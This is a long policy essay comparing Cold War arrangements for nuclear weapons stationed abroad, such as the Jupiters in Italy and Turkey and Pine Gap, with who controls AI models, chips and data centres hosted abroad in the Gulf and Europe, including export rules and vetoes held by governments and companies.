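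In 1975 the United States still had nuclear weapons in Turkey. According to the National Security Archive (2019), General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Ford that the Turks had behaved responsibly, although "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, planned to avoid a "nasty incident" by telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and getting the weapons out. So Turkey could shut the bases and the United States could remove the weapons, each without the other's consent.

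Congress lifted the embargo in 1978, partly because the United States wanted the bases back, and a new agreement followed in 1980. Turkey still treated the use of its territory as a political decision. In March 2003 the government asked parliament to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The motion narrowly failed, and the United States had to invade without a northern front. Turkey had weeks to consider that request, while it would have had fifteen minutes to stop a Jupiter launch.

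### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who can start it | Who can stop a use | What the host can see | Who can remove or end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiters in Italy | Both governments together | Either government | Italian crews ran the missiles | The United States, in practice | 1960 to 1963 |
| Jupiters in Turkey | Both on paper; mostly American crews | The United States; Turkey on paper, and through its crew at one site from October 1962 | Little until Turkish crews arrived | The United States, in practice | 1961 to 1963 |
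| Soviet weapons in Cuba | Moscow; local Soviet commanders could physically fire the shorter-range weapons | Moscow | Whatever the Soviets told it | Moscow | 59 days for the warheads |
| Multilateral force (planned) | Members together; exact rule never settled | The United States, and probably other members | No host; mixed crews on every ship | No member alone | Never deployed |
| NATO bombs for host aircraft | The US president, with host pilots | The United States, or the host by grounding its aircraft | Policy and planning; Americans guard the bombs | The United States can take the bombs; the host can give up its role | Since the 1950s |
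| Pine Gap | Mostly the United States, with Australians helping to set the schedule | The United States; Australia can withdraw consent to a purpose | Australian staff work inside; a few ministers get full briefings | Either government, on three years' notice under the 1998 terms | Since 1966 |

### Where a host's influence comes from

Italy had the strongest formal veto of any host in the table, but it still lost its missiles. Australia cannot veto any task at Pine Gap, yet over the decades it has gained senior posts, a share of the intelligence and the right to be told about new equipment.

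The main reason is probably that the United States needed the Australian site more than it needed the Jupiter sites. Polaris submarines could do the Jupiters' job without using anyone's territory. Ball, who had strongly criticised other American facilities in Australia, told the 1999 inquiry that Pine Gap's satellites collected signals that nobody could intercept by other means, and such satellites need a ground station within view. Paul Dibb, who once oversaw the base for Australia's defence department, expects it to be China's most urgent nuclear target in a war. Like the Jupiters, the base endangers its host because it is valuable to the United States.

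But Australia needs the United States too. Marles argued that it could not rely fully on American nuclear protection without contributing to the alliance, so carrying out a threat to close Pine Gap would hurt Australia, and the threat might be hard to believe. Turkey did carry out its threat, but only after Congress had cut off its military aid, which left it with less to lose. A right to end the lease is most useful to a host that could manage without what it gets in return.

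A host also has to know what is happening before it can object. Italy never asked what the Americans had brought to Aviano, and Whitlam found out about the nuclear alert only afterwards. The best remedy is for the host to have its own staff inside the installation, provided they report to their own government and someone there is willing to act on what they learn.

Those staff also give the host a veto if the system cannot run without them. An Italian pilot at Ghedi can refuse to take off with the bomb, and nobody else is assigned to fly it. If the Australians at Pine Gap walked out, the Americans would be short-handed but could probably keep the satellites working, as American airmen kept the Jupiters in Turkey on alert without Turkish crews.

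## Which parts of an AI system correspond to the missile, the warhead and the launch key?

Turkey was to own its Jupiters while the United States owned the warheads, an arrangement that Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls "cumbersome". Running an American model in a data centre outside Milan can easily involve more than two owners. One firm owns the building, a cloud provider owns the chips, the developer owns the weights, and a hospital owns the records it sends in. Still, most parts of the missile have a rough counterpart in an AI system.

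| Jupiter in Italy | American model in Milan | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Missile and launch site | Chips and data centre | They stand on the host's soil and can do little until somebody adds the guarded part |
| Warhead | Weights | The supplier guards this part and wants it back |
| Guidance system | Serving software | Whoever sets it decides where the machine aims |
| Launch key | Permission to run | Withholding it stops the machine |
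| American custodians | Developer's engineers | They can refuse to act, and they can disable the system |
| Italian launch crew | Local data centre staff | The host can order them to stop |

The closest match is between the warhead and the model's weights. Each holds most of its system's value and danger, and the supplier wants to keep it out of other hands. When the U.S. Air Force (1963) planned the withdrawal of the Jupiters, it wanted the warheads, re-entry vehicles and guidance systems back. A developer leaving a site in Milan would likewise want its weights and serving software back, and would not much care about the building. The legal position differs, though, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the Atomic Energy Act would never have allowed a warhead to be shared that way.

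Chips are less like a missile because they can be reused. A Jupiter had one purpose, and when the Air Force looked for other uses for it, nobody wanted it. The same chips can run an American model and, later that day, a published French or Chinese one. A host that owns its chips is therefore better off than Italy was, because it keeps something useful after the supplier leaves.

The launch key is the loosest match. A Jupiter key was a piece of metal that an officer turned at a particular moment. Permission to run an AI system may consist of an account that the developer can close, passwords that let engineers start and stop the servers, and sometimes a code that decrypts the weights. The host government usually holds none of these, so it has no equivalent of an officer in the Jupiter launch trailer. It can use courts, police and its control over the electricity supply to stop the whole system,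 but these are poorly suited to stopping only part of it.

Developers' engineers already act much as the American custodians did. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a similar division of control, although the agreement is between a company and its own country's military, so no host state is involved. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, refuses to install them on the military's own devices in the field, and runs the safety software itself. Engineers with security clearances help the users, cleared safety researchers monitor the work, and the company can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

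Italian soldiers could have overpowered the custodians at a Jupiter site, but a host state's soldiers cannot reach an engineer who controls an AI system from California. Remote custody is safer for the supplier, and it deprives the host state of a crude form of power that Italy had in 1960.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When the Americans withdrew their warheads from Italy in 1963, they could count them to confirm that none were left. Counting can't confirm that a host has given up a model's weights, because an operator who hands back a drive, or wipes it in front of witnesses, may have kept another copy. A model that fills a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. A host with access to readable weights would therefore be in a much stronger position than Italy, which could not return a warhead and also keep it. But developers know this and have good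 reason to keep readable weights away from hosts, so for most hosts the advantage is theoretical. A developer could also keep a copy that the host wants destroyed. If it adapts a model using Italian patient records, Italy may want that version deleted when the contract ends, and would have to take the developer's word that it had been.

Italy's consent to a launch covered one act. A busy model might answer ten million requests a day, too many for any government to consider one by one, so a government has to consent to classes of use, as Australia does at Pine Gap. OpenAI's contract similarly allows "all lawful purposes" and then lists exceptions, including the surveillance of Americans at home. In March 2026 the two sides also excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement.

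Consent to a class of use is a weaker right than Italy's, because an approved class can include uses the host would have refused. But the host can learn by trial, as it could not with a Jupiter launch, because most individual answers do little harm and it can withdraw its consent if a class of use turns out badly.

The Jupiters served their purpose while standing on their pads, so Italy could have refused to launch them throughout the deployment and still had the status it wanted from them. An AI system is useful only while it is running, so a host that refuses to let it run loses something every hour, and loses far more if, for example, a hospital has let go of the staff who used to do the work. Losing contact is also more dangerous with AI. When a government lost contact with a Jupiter site, the missile stayed where it was, which was usually the safest result, but if a hospital's model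 stops because a connection has failed, patients may suffer. A host therefore loses more by using its veto than Italy would have, and has more reason to fear the supplier's veto.

A host country also has less leverage over an AI model than over a missile because the model can do most of its work from thousands of miles away. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Chrysler SM-78/PGM-19A Jupiter Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile*, the Jupiter's range required bases on the edge of the Soviet Union. This gave Italy and Turkey bargaining power. If Italy forbids a use of an AI model, the developer may be able to serve the same customer from Frankfurt or Virginia, much as Polaris submarines replaced the Jupiters.

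An AI supplier can also withdraw its system remotely, which leaves a host state in a much weaker position than Italy on this point. Removing the Jupiters took Kennedy almost six months, a package of weapons and a general's trip to Ankara. In June 2026, the American developer Anthropic halted access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). The shutoff was brief, but Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that it increased Europe's desire for its own AI. Austria responded by urging the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*. Hosting would protect against a cut-off only if the system could keep running without its developer. If a data centre in Vienna needed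 permission from California to run, it would stop working when that permission was withdrawn.

An AI system can also change after the host has agreed to it. The Jupiter that left Italy was essentially the missile that had arrived, whereas a developer may replace a model's weights several times a year and adjust its filters at any time. A host that tested a model in January could be hosting a more capable one in June. Under its agreement with the government, OpenAI keeps the right to update the classifiers, the programs that check for forbidden uses. It also maintains that the contract holds the government to the surveillance and autonomous-weapons rules in force when they signed, even if those rules later change. For its consent to mean as much as Italy's did, a host would need similar protection against changes in the model, such as the notice of new equipment that Australia gets at Pine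 Gap.

Finally, a cloud provider or AI developer can end a service by its own decision, whereas Chrysler, which built the Jupiters and whose technicians helped install them, had no say in whether anyone fired one. In September 2025 Microsoft ended services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message from Microsoft's president to employees, says that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that its review found evidence supporting parts of the report.

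*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) concludes that private companies, as well as governments, now hold "kill switches", and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether Washington should have a say in their use. A host therefore faces one more party that can block its use of an AI system. But the company also wants customers in the host country, and may have staff and property there that the host's courts can reach. Italy had no comparable hold over SACEUR. A host therefore probably has more power than Italy had in ordinary commercial disputes, but less in a crisis, when the company's own government can give it orders.

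### A hospital network and a defence ministry

Suppose the data centre outside Milan serves two customers with the same model. An Italian hospital network uses it to summarise patient records. The defence ministry of an allied country uses it to pick out targets from intercepted phone calls. The Italian government wants to forbid the targeting and leave the hospitals alone. (If the ministry were Italian, the government could just order it to stop.)

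Cutting the power would interrupt service to both the ministry and the hospitals. The ministry might resume work within minutes using a data centre in another country, but the hospitals might be unable to do so if Italian law required their records to stay in Italy. Cutting the power could therefore do more harm to the hospitals, which Italy wanted to protect, than to the ministry.

Closing the ministry's account would be more precise. Microsoft did roughly this to the Israeli unit when it disabled particular subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for the country. Closing an account could still cut off uses that Italy might not want to stop, since the ministry may also rely on the model for its payroll or its military hospitals. A customer that sees the closure coming can also prepare. Berger cites Israeli military officials who told reporters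 that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that the army's operations had suffered no damage. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but copying data before a deadline is not difficult.

Somebody has to examine the requests in order to stop only the targeting. Suppose the model receives ten million requests a day, of which one million come from the ministry and 10,000 of those concern targeting. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the targeting requests and wrongly blocks 1% of all other requests.

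| Where the filter applies | Targeting requests blocked | Targeting requests missed | Other ministry requests blocked | Hospital requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 90,000 |
| Ministry's account only | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 0 |

Filtering only the ministry's account leaves the hospitals' requests unaffected and catches as many targeting requests. This works only if the ministry uses its own account, and it could instead buy access through a contractor with a harmless name. Even if it does use its own account, 500 forbidden requests get through each day. An Italian officer could stop a launch by withholding his key, whereas a filter only makes forbidden use less frequent and more difficult.

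The ally will not want Italian officials reading its intercepts, so the developer will probably run the filter, and Italy will have to trust a foreign company to enforce an Italian prohibition. If the ministry's copy of the model ran on separate machines, Italy could at least cut their power without affecting the hospitals. That would be the closest equivalent to a Jupiter site, where the missiles Italy might refuse to use stood apart from everything else.

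All of this assumes that Italy knows what the ministry is doing. The Netherlands did not know in the Israeli case, although the servers were on its territory. According to the reporting that Berger summarises, the servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. Members of parliament asked whether Microsoft's data centre at Middenmeer was storing the intercepted calls. The government replied in writing that it could not judge, and that data centre operators do not have to tell the authorities what type of data they hold, according to the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, promised to ask for more information and said that any prosecution would be a matter for the public prosecutors, according to Arab News' *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof*.

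Microsoft did not look at the data either. Smith wrote that the company had respected its customer's privacy and worked from its own business records, and he thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The host state and the company both learned from journalists what was happening in the building, and it was the company that then stopped it.

### The argument over nuclear analogies

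Many researchers doubt that much about AI can be learned from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that try to draw lessons from it and sorted them under four headings: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. None of the headings covers weapons that one country stations in another, so the Jupiters are a less familiar comparison than the Manhattan Project or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

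Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but argues that comparing them can still be useful. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One study in her review attributes the plan's failure to the Soviet belief that it would preserve American dominance. Nuclear history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once discussed them seriously. The comparison is useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

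This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it is almost impossible to refute, since similarities would support the analogy and differences would be instructive. A custody comparison should meet a harder test, because it is meant to show whether governments could copy an arrangement, which requires the parts to behave alike.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the opposing case on three grounds. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. It has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as they can enriched uranium. Its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. The commentary concludes that a regime like the IAEA's, which it describes as an export cartel, cannot work for AI, and recommends ordinary standards bodies instead.

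These objections, and others that Hatz collects, were mostly aimed at non-proliferation, the effort to keep dangerous technology from spreading to more countries. A custody agreement only has to let two governments and a company control one installation that all of them know about.

| Objection | For non-proliferation | For a custody agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI has countless civilian uses | Broad controls would block harmless uses | Serious: refusing the machine means refusing the hospital too |
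| No ingredient is as scarce as enriched uranium | Serious: others can build their own | Minor: the agreement covers one installation |
| Value rises gradually | An older model is still worth spreading | Mixed: a copy the host keeps loses value as newer models appear |
| Software is hard to detect | Serious: states can hide it | Minor for finding the system, serious for knowing its use |
| Private companies lead the field | Governments cannot speak for everyone | Serious: a company holds a key |
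| States disagree about the risks | Serious: a treaty needs many signatures | Minor: two governments can want different things and still agree |
| AI changes quickly | Rules go out of date | Serious: the host's consent goes out of date |

The objection about scarce ingredients is disputed even in the debate it comes from. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) points out that so few firms can make advanced chips that their supply chain is more concentrated than uranium's. AI Frontiers acknowledges the concentration but expects it to be temporary, and cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China to show how hard chips are to track after they are sold. Neither point matters much to an agreement about a known building outside Milan.

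A related argument in the commentary is that if open models follow closely behind the best ones, they may be good enough for most business and military purposes. This matters because a host with an adequate substitute can manage without the original, which strengthens its bargaining position. Italy lacked that advantage because it had nowhere else to get a warhead.

Baker also notes that inspectors under nuclear treaties count missiles and measure uranium, but have never had to verify what a piece of software was doing. This is a bigger problem for custody than for non-proliferation. Baker's fairly optimistic view of AI treaties concerns rules on training models with very large numbers of chips. A host that wants to separate hospital work from targeting has to verify how a finished model is used, and nuclear arms control offers little guidance on that.

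The permissive action link, the coded lock that Kennedy ordered for NATO's nuclear weapons, looks like the most promising precedent to borrow. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cited Cold War cooperation with the Soviet Union on these locks as a precedent for helping a rival make its AI safer. It warned that such help might also advance the rival's capabilities, and described discussing risk management and incident reporting as safer than sharing technology.

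In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, Jeffrey Ding compared American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including some that failed. Ding found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the parties both affected whether this kind of technical help was possible. A general description of a complicated safety device is not enough, so engineers from both sides have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing its secrets. Hatz thinks these findings bear on whether proposals such as "Permissive Action Links for AI" are feasible.

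Ding was writing about rivals, each with its own weapons to lock. Between allies, the same difficulty falls mainly on the host. The United States could have locked the Jupiter warheads without telling Italy how the locks worked, because the locks protected only the American veto. A developer can likewise lock its own weights without explaining how. But a host that wants a working veto of its own needs to know that the system will stop when the host refuses, and its engineers would have to examine the serving software to be sure. They would probably also learn a good deal about how the developer runs its models, which the developer would rather keep private.

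## Who controls AI systems hosted abroad today?

In the biggest AI projects that American companies are building abroad, the host country usually owns the building and an American company usually runs the software inside it. The host can shut everything down, but no published agreement lets it forbid one use of a model and allow the rest. The United States has kept a say over who may use the chips long after approving their export.

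### The Gulf campuses

The largest project is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled it in May 2025 as a ten-square-mile campus that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI firm G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners. Only American hyperscalers (the giant cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers would have access to its computing power.

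G42 is hard to separate from the state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026.

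*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Stargate UAE with three other Gulf deals. The deals differ considerably in how much the American side operates and how much the host controls.

The best-documented case is Microsoft's partnership with G42. In April 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. G42 owns the data centres, and Microsoft runs its own cloud and AI software in an enclave inside them. Microsoft has also considered isolating the chips and model weights from the rest of the site in a "vault within a vault".

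Microsoft and G42 signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which is a contract between the two companies, though both governments helped shape it. G42 has to check its customers and exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. Disputes go to arbitration in London, so Microsoft does not have to rely on Emirati courts. Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. The agreement seems to cover only the systems Microsoft operates, not G42's projects with other suppliers.

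The weights of frontier models are almost certainly in the UAE already. In late 2025 Microsoft wrote that it was using its chips there to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the weights must be in the country at least while the models run. Microsoft did not specify which versions it ran there or where it stored copies of the weights. It also had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, nearly 100 of them engineers.

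Control of Stargate UAE is less settled. G42 funds and owns it, and Chavez expects OpenAI and other American firms to supply and operate the models and cloud services. As of October 2025, the project had no equivalent of the Microsoft agreement, and the partners had not explained who would govern its daily operations.

Saudi Arabia has made two deals through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In the first, Amazon and Humain are investing over $5 billion in an "AI Zone". Amazon will run the cloud and Humain will build and run its own language models on it, but neither has disclosed who will own the buildings. In the second, Humain buys chips from Nvidia, starting with 18,000, and operates the data centres itself. Nvidia is then a supplier, much as Chrysler was for the Jupiters. Of the four deals, Chavez thinks this one gives the host the most autonomy. Humain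 has continued its work through this year's war with Iran. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that it still plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity and hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion.

Chavez's main worry about arrangements like Humain's is that a site will gradually expand beyond what American officials reviewed. An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, then some cooling, then another building. Each step looks minor and complies with the rules, but no American official ever reviewed the resulting site. The further American firms are from daily operations, the harder this is to notice. That seems right, though Saudi Arabia is presumably paying in large part for that distance.

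### The terms on the chips

The American government's main instrument is the export licence. On 19 November 2025, it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing any. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the details.

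Relying on press reports from before the approvals, Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require logs, audits and access for American inspectors. Such conditions protect the supplier against theft and diversion, which also worried the Joint Committee in 1960, but they don't give the host a say.

In July 2026 Washington relaxed its export controls on advanced AI chips for the UAE, but not for Saudi Arabia. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, can now receive these chips without a licence. So can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the change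 as recognition of the UAE's military partnership, including its support during the American campaign against Iran. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

An Emirati ministry with its own chips can run any model whose weights it can get, which gives it more independence than Italy ever had with the Jupiter missiles. But the exemption leaves out state-owned companies and government contractors. An Emirati firm that wants to pass chips to another firm in the same city still needs an American licence unless the recipient and all the end users are on the approved list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, also keeps an officer in the country to watch for diversion.

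The exemption for G42 and Core42 is also temporary, expiring on 6 April 2027. By then, the two firms must either become American companies or apply again. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, welcomed the July rule and dismissed some of the commentary on it as inaccurate.

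The United States is offering the UAE's leading AI firm easy access to chips on condition that the firm becomes an American company. The UAE would keep the land and the power stations, but the company running its data centres would be subject to American law on much more than chips.

### The November rule

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also controlled whom a foreign data centre may serve. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports advanced AI chips or passes them on, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

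The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Stargate UAE's first phase is supposed to hold around 100,000 chips of a much faster type. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's computing between sites.

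The rule still applies after the chips are sold. An operator that bought them for a hospital needs a licence to transfer them later to a data centre with large Chinese customers, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting the same chips remotely.

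The supplier state therefore has something close to a use veto, though it depends on customers' nationality rather than on what they do with the computing. It is uncertain how well this will work, because exporters are liable only for what they know, and a parent company can be hard to trace. The threat to withhold future chips would have little effect on an operator that already had all it wanted, but chips go out of date so quickly that few operators can be in that position for long.

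The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for recipients headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur may therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The quickest way for these countries to get a modern data centre is to let an American firm own it, but the local government then gives up control of one more part of the system.

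The rule also abolished a control on model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had created a special export category for the weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the regulation containing that category, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category. American export law now has detailed rules for the chips but no special category for the weights, although sanctions and other general laws could still block a transfer. This is the reverse of the law on the Jupiters, which was strictest about the warhead. Guarding the weights is now mostly left to developers, who do so for their own commercial reasons.

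### What the host can do

Chavez warns that without clearer legal terms, a host's sovereignty over the buildings and equipment may eventually override American influence. If the UAE seized Microsoft's enclave, it would gain thousands of chips, which it could use for models with published weights. Whether it could also use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would depend on encryption and any hardware locks. An arbitrator in London could order G42 to pay Microsoft but could not recover the servers.

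Afterwards the UAE would get no more chips, repairs or updates, and other foreign companies would hesitate to build there. Because of these losses, a host can effectively carry out this threat only once, though it can keep making it for years.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines the same power from Washington's perspective. It warns that a host's laws may allow it to compel a company to disclose data or change how a site operates. If a large share of American AI came to depend on foreign sites, their hosts could use that dependence during a diplomatic dispute, because moving would be slow and expensive. The paper opens a nine-month project, which Google's philanthropic arm is funding, and does not yet estimate how likely these outcomes are. It considers which work should go to which countries and on what conditions,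 and does not oppose foreign hosting as such.

The argument about dependence is stronger for training than for inference (answering users' requests). A developer that loses an inference data centre can send the requests elsewhere if it has spare chips. A training cluster with 100,000 chips is harder to replace, so hosting one gives a country the sort of leverage that Australia gets from Pine Gap. Most of the arrangements described here are wholly or partly for inference, although Humain also wants to train models.

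The Gulf states also have influence through money. OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, its state investors and energy companies, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Gulf funds are also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion for the company. Chavez thinks that this kind of dependence could give the Gulf states leverage over American firms, which might soften their positions on governance or human rights to keep their investors. Turkey needed American aid when it accepted the Jupiters, whereas the UAE is helping to pay for its supplier's data centres in the United States.

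Hosts without that kind of money have mostly used data law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The order was blunt, but it got OpenAI to change the service, and Italy needed only the legal power to penalise the company, not a data centre on its soil. However, a government can only act this way on what it knows about, and the Dutch government did not know what Microsoft's servers at Middenmeer held.

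### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the structures and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted more than six months later.

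In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

Iran has attacked ordinary commercial data centres in the Gulf, the kind of attack that critics of the Jupiter missiles feared but that never happened to the missiles. Requiring the hosts' consent to each use of the data centres would have given them little protection, because Iran targeted the buildings for their symbolism as well as their function.

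The UAE has been quietly revising its plans, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The later phases will probably be spread across the country, and officials are considering underground halls, air defences and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Spreading the computing out would make it harder to destroy. It would also give American inspectors more places to visit, and it might let the UAE house military and civilian work in separate buildings, making it easier to turn one off without the other.

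### European "sovereign" clouds

European governments worry more about the American government's access to data than about drones. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French consent. He added that this had not happened.

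The other fear is that an American order could end the service itself. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that its contacts with the court had led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. The two accounts are compatible, since the court could keep its service while its chief prosecutor lost access because of American sanctions.

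Microsoft had tried to calm such fears in April 2025 by promising to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. These are serious commitments, but they imply that Washington can issue such an order.

Cloud companies now sell two kinds of protection. One is a separate cloud that an American company still owns. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, in the German state of Brandenburg, has staff who live in the EU, and Amazon designed it to keep running if disconnected from the rest of the company. If the US government ordered Amazon to close it, whether it closed would depend on whether the European managers obeyed their parent company or European law.

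In the other kind of arrangement, a European company runs the American software. Chavez mentions Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud in France, and a partnership between Google and the German firm T-Systems. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, so an American order to Microsoft would not bind the people operating the servers. It could stop Microsoft from sending them updates. The software would then keep working, but its security holes would accumulate. The customer would have perhaps a year or two to find a replacement, instead of losing everything overnight.

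For AI, that protection depends on whether the model itself runs in the sovereign cloud. If a hospital runs a model with published weights on Bleu's servers, nobody in America can switch it off. If the hospital sends its requests from Bleu to a model in an American developer's own data centre, the sovereign cloud protects the patient records but not the hospital's access to the model. A developer could agree to install its best weights on European machines, and there are proposals for such arrangements, but it would give up some of its control.

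### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

A data embassy protects the state that sends its servers abroad against the state that hosts them, which reverses the usual worry. Estonia runs nearly all its public services online and borders Russia. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important registers in a Luxembourg government data centre. If an invasion or cyberattack destroyed the originals, the Estonian state could keep operating from the copies.

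Luxembourg agreed to treat the space rather like an embassy. Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's permission, and its courts cannot order a search or seizure there. Estonia alone decides what runs on the machines. Luxembourg provides the building and the electricity, so it could physically turn the machines off, but doing so would break the treaty.

Luxembourg risked little by giving Estonia generous terms, since a backup of Estonia's land register is no danger to anyone in Luxembourg. Hosting a powerful AI model that served customers at home and abroad would be riskier. Even so, in April 2025 Saudi Arabia published for consultation a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under foreign law. A host mainly interested in attracting investment may give up control over how AI systems are used as readily as Turkey accepted the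 American draft in 1959.

### Who holds which power

The table lists who controls AI systems hosted abroad in late 2026, as far as published terms and plans show. The US government can also refuse to allow more chips to go to any of the Gulf projects.

| Arrangement | Start | Stop | Inspect | Update | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in G42's buildings | Microsoft | Microsoft; the UAE by law or by cutting the power | Microsoft; a joint committee reviews compliance | Microsoft | Microsoft can withdraw the models; the UAE can close the site |
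| Stargate UAE (as planned) | OpenAI and other American firms | The same firms; the UAE by law or by cutting the power | Not published | The American firms | The firms can withdraw the models; G42 keeps the buildings |
| Amazon and Humain | Amazon for the cloud, Humain for its own models | Either company; Saudi Arabia by law | Not published | Each for its own part | Amazon can end its service |
| Humain with Nvidia chips | Humain | Humain | Humain; probably American inspectors | Humain, using Nvidia's software | Humain |
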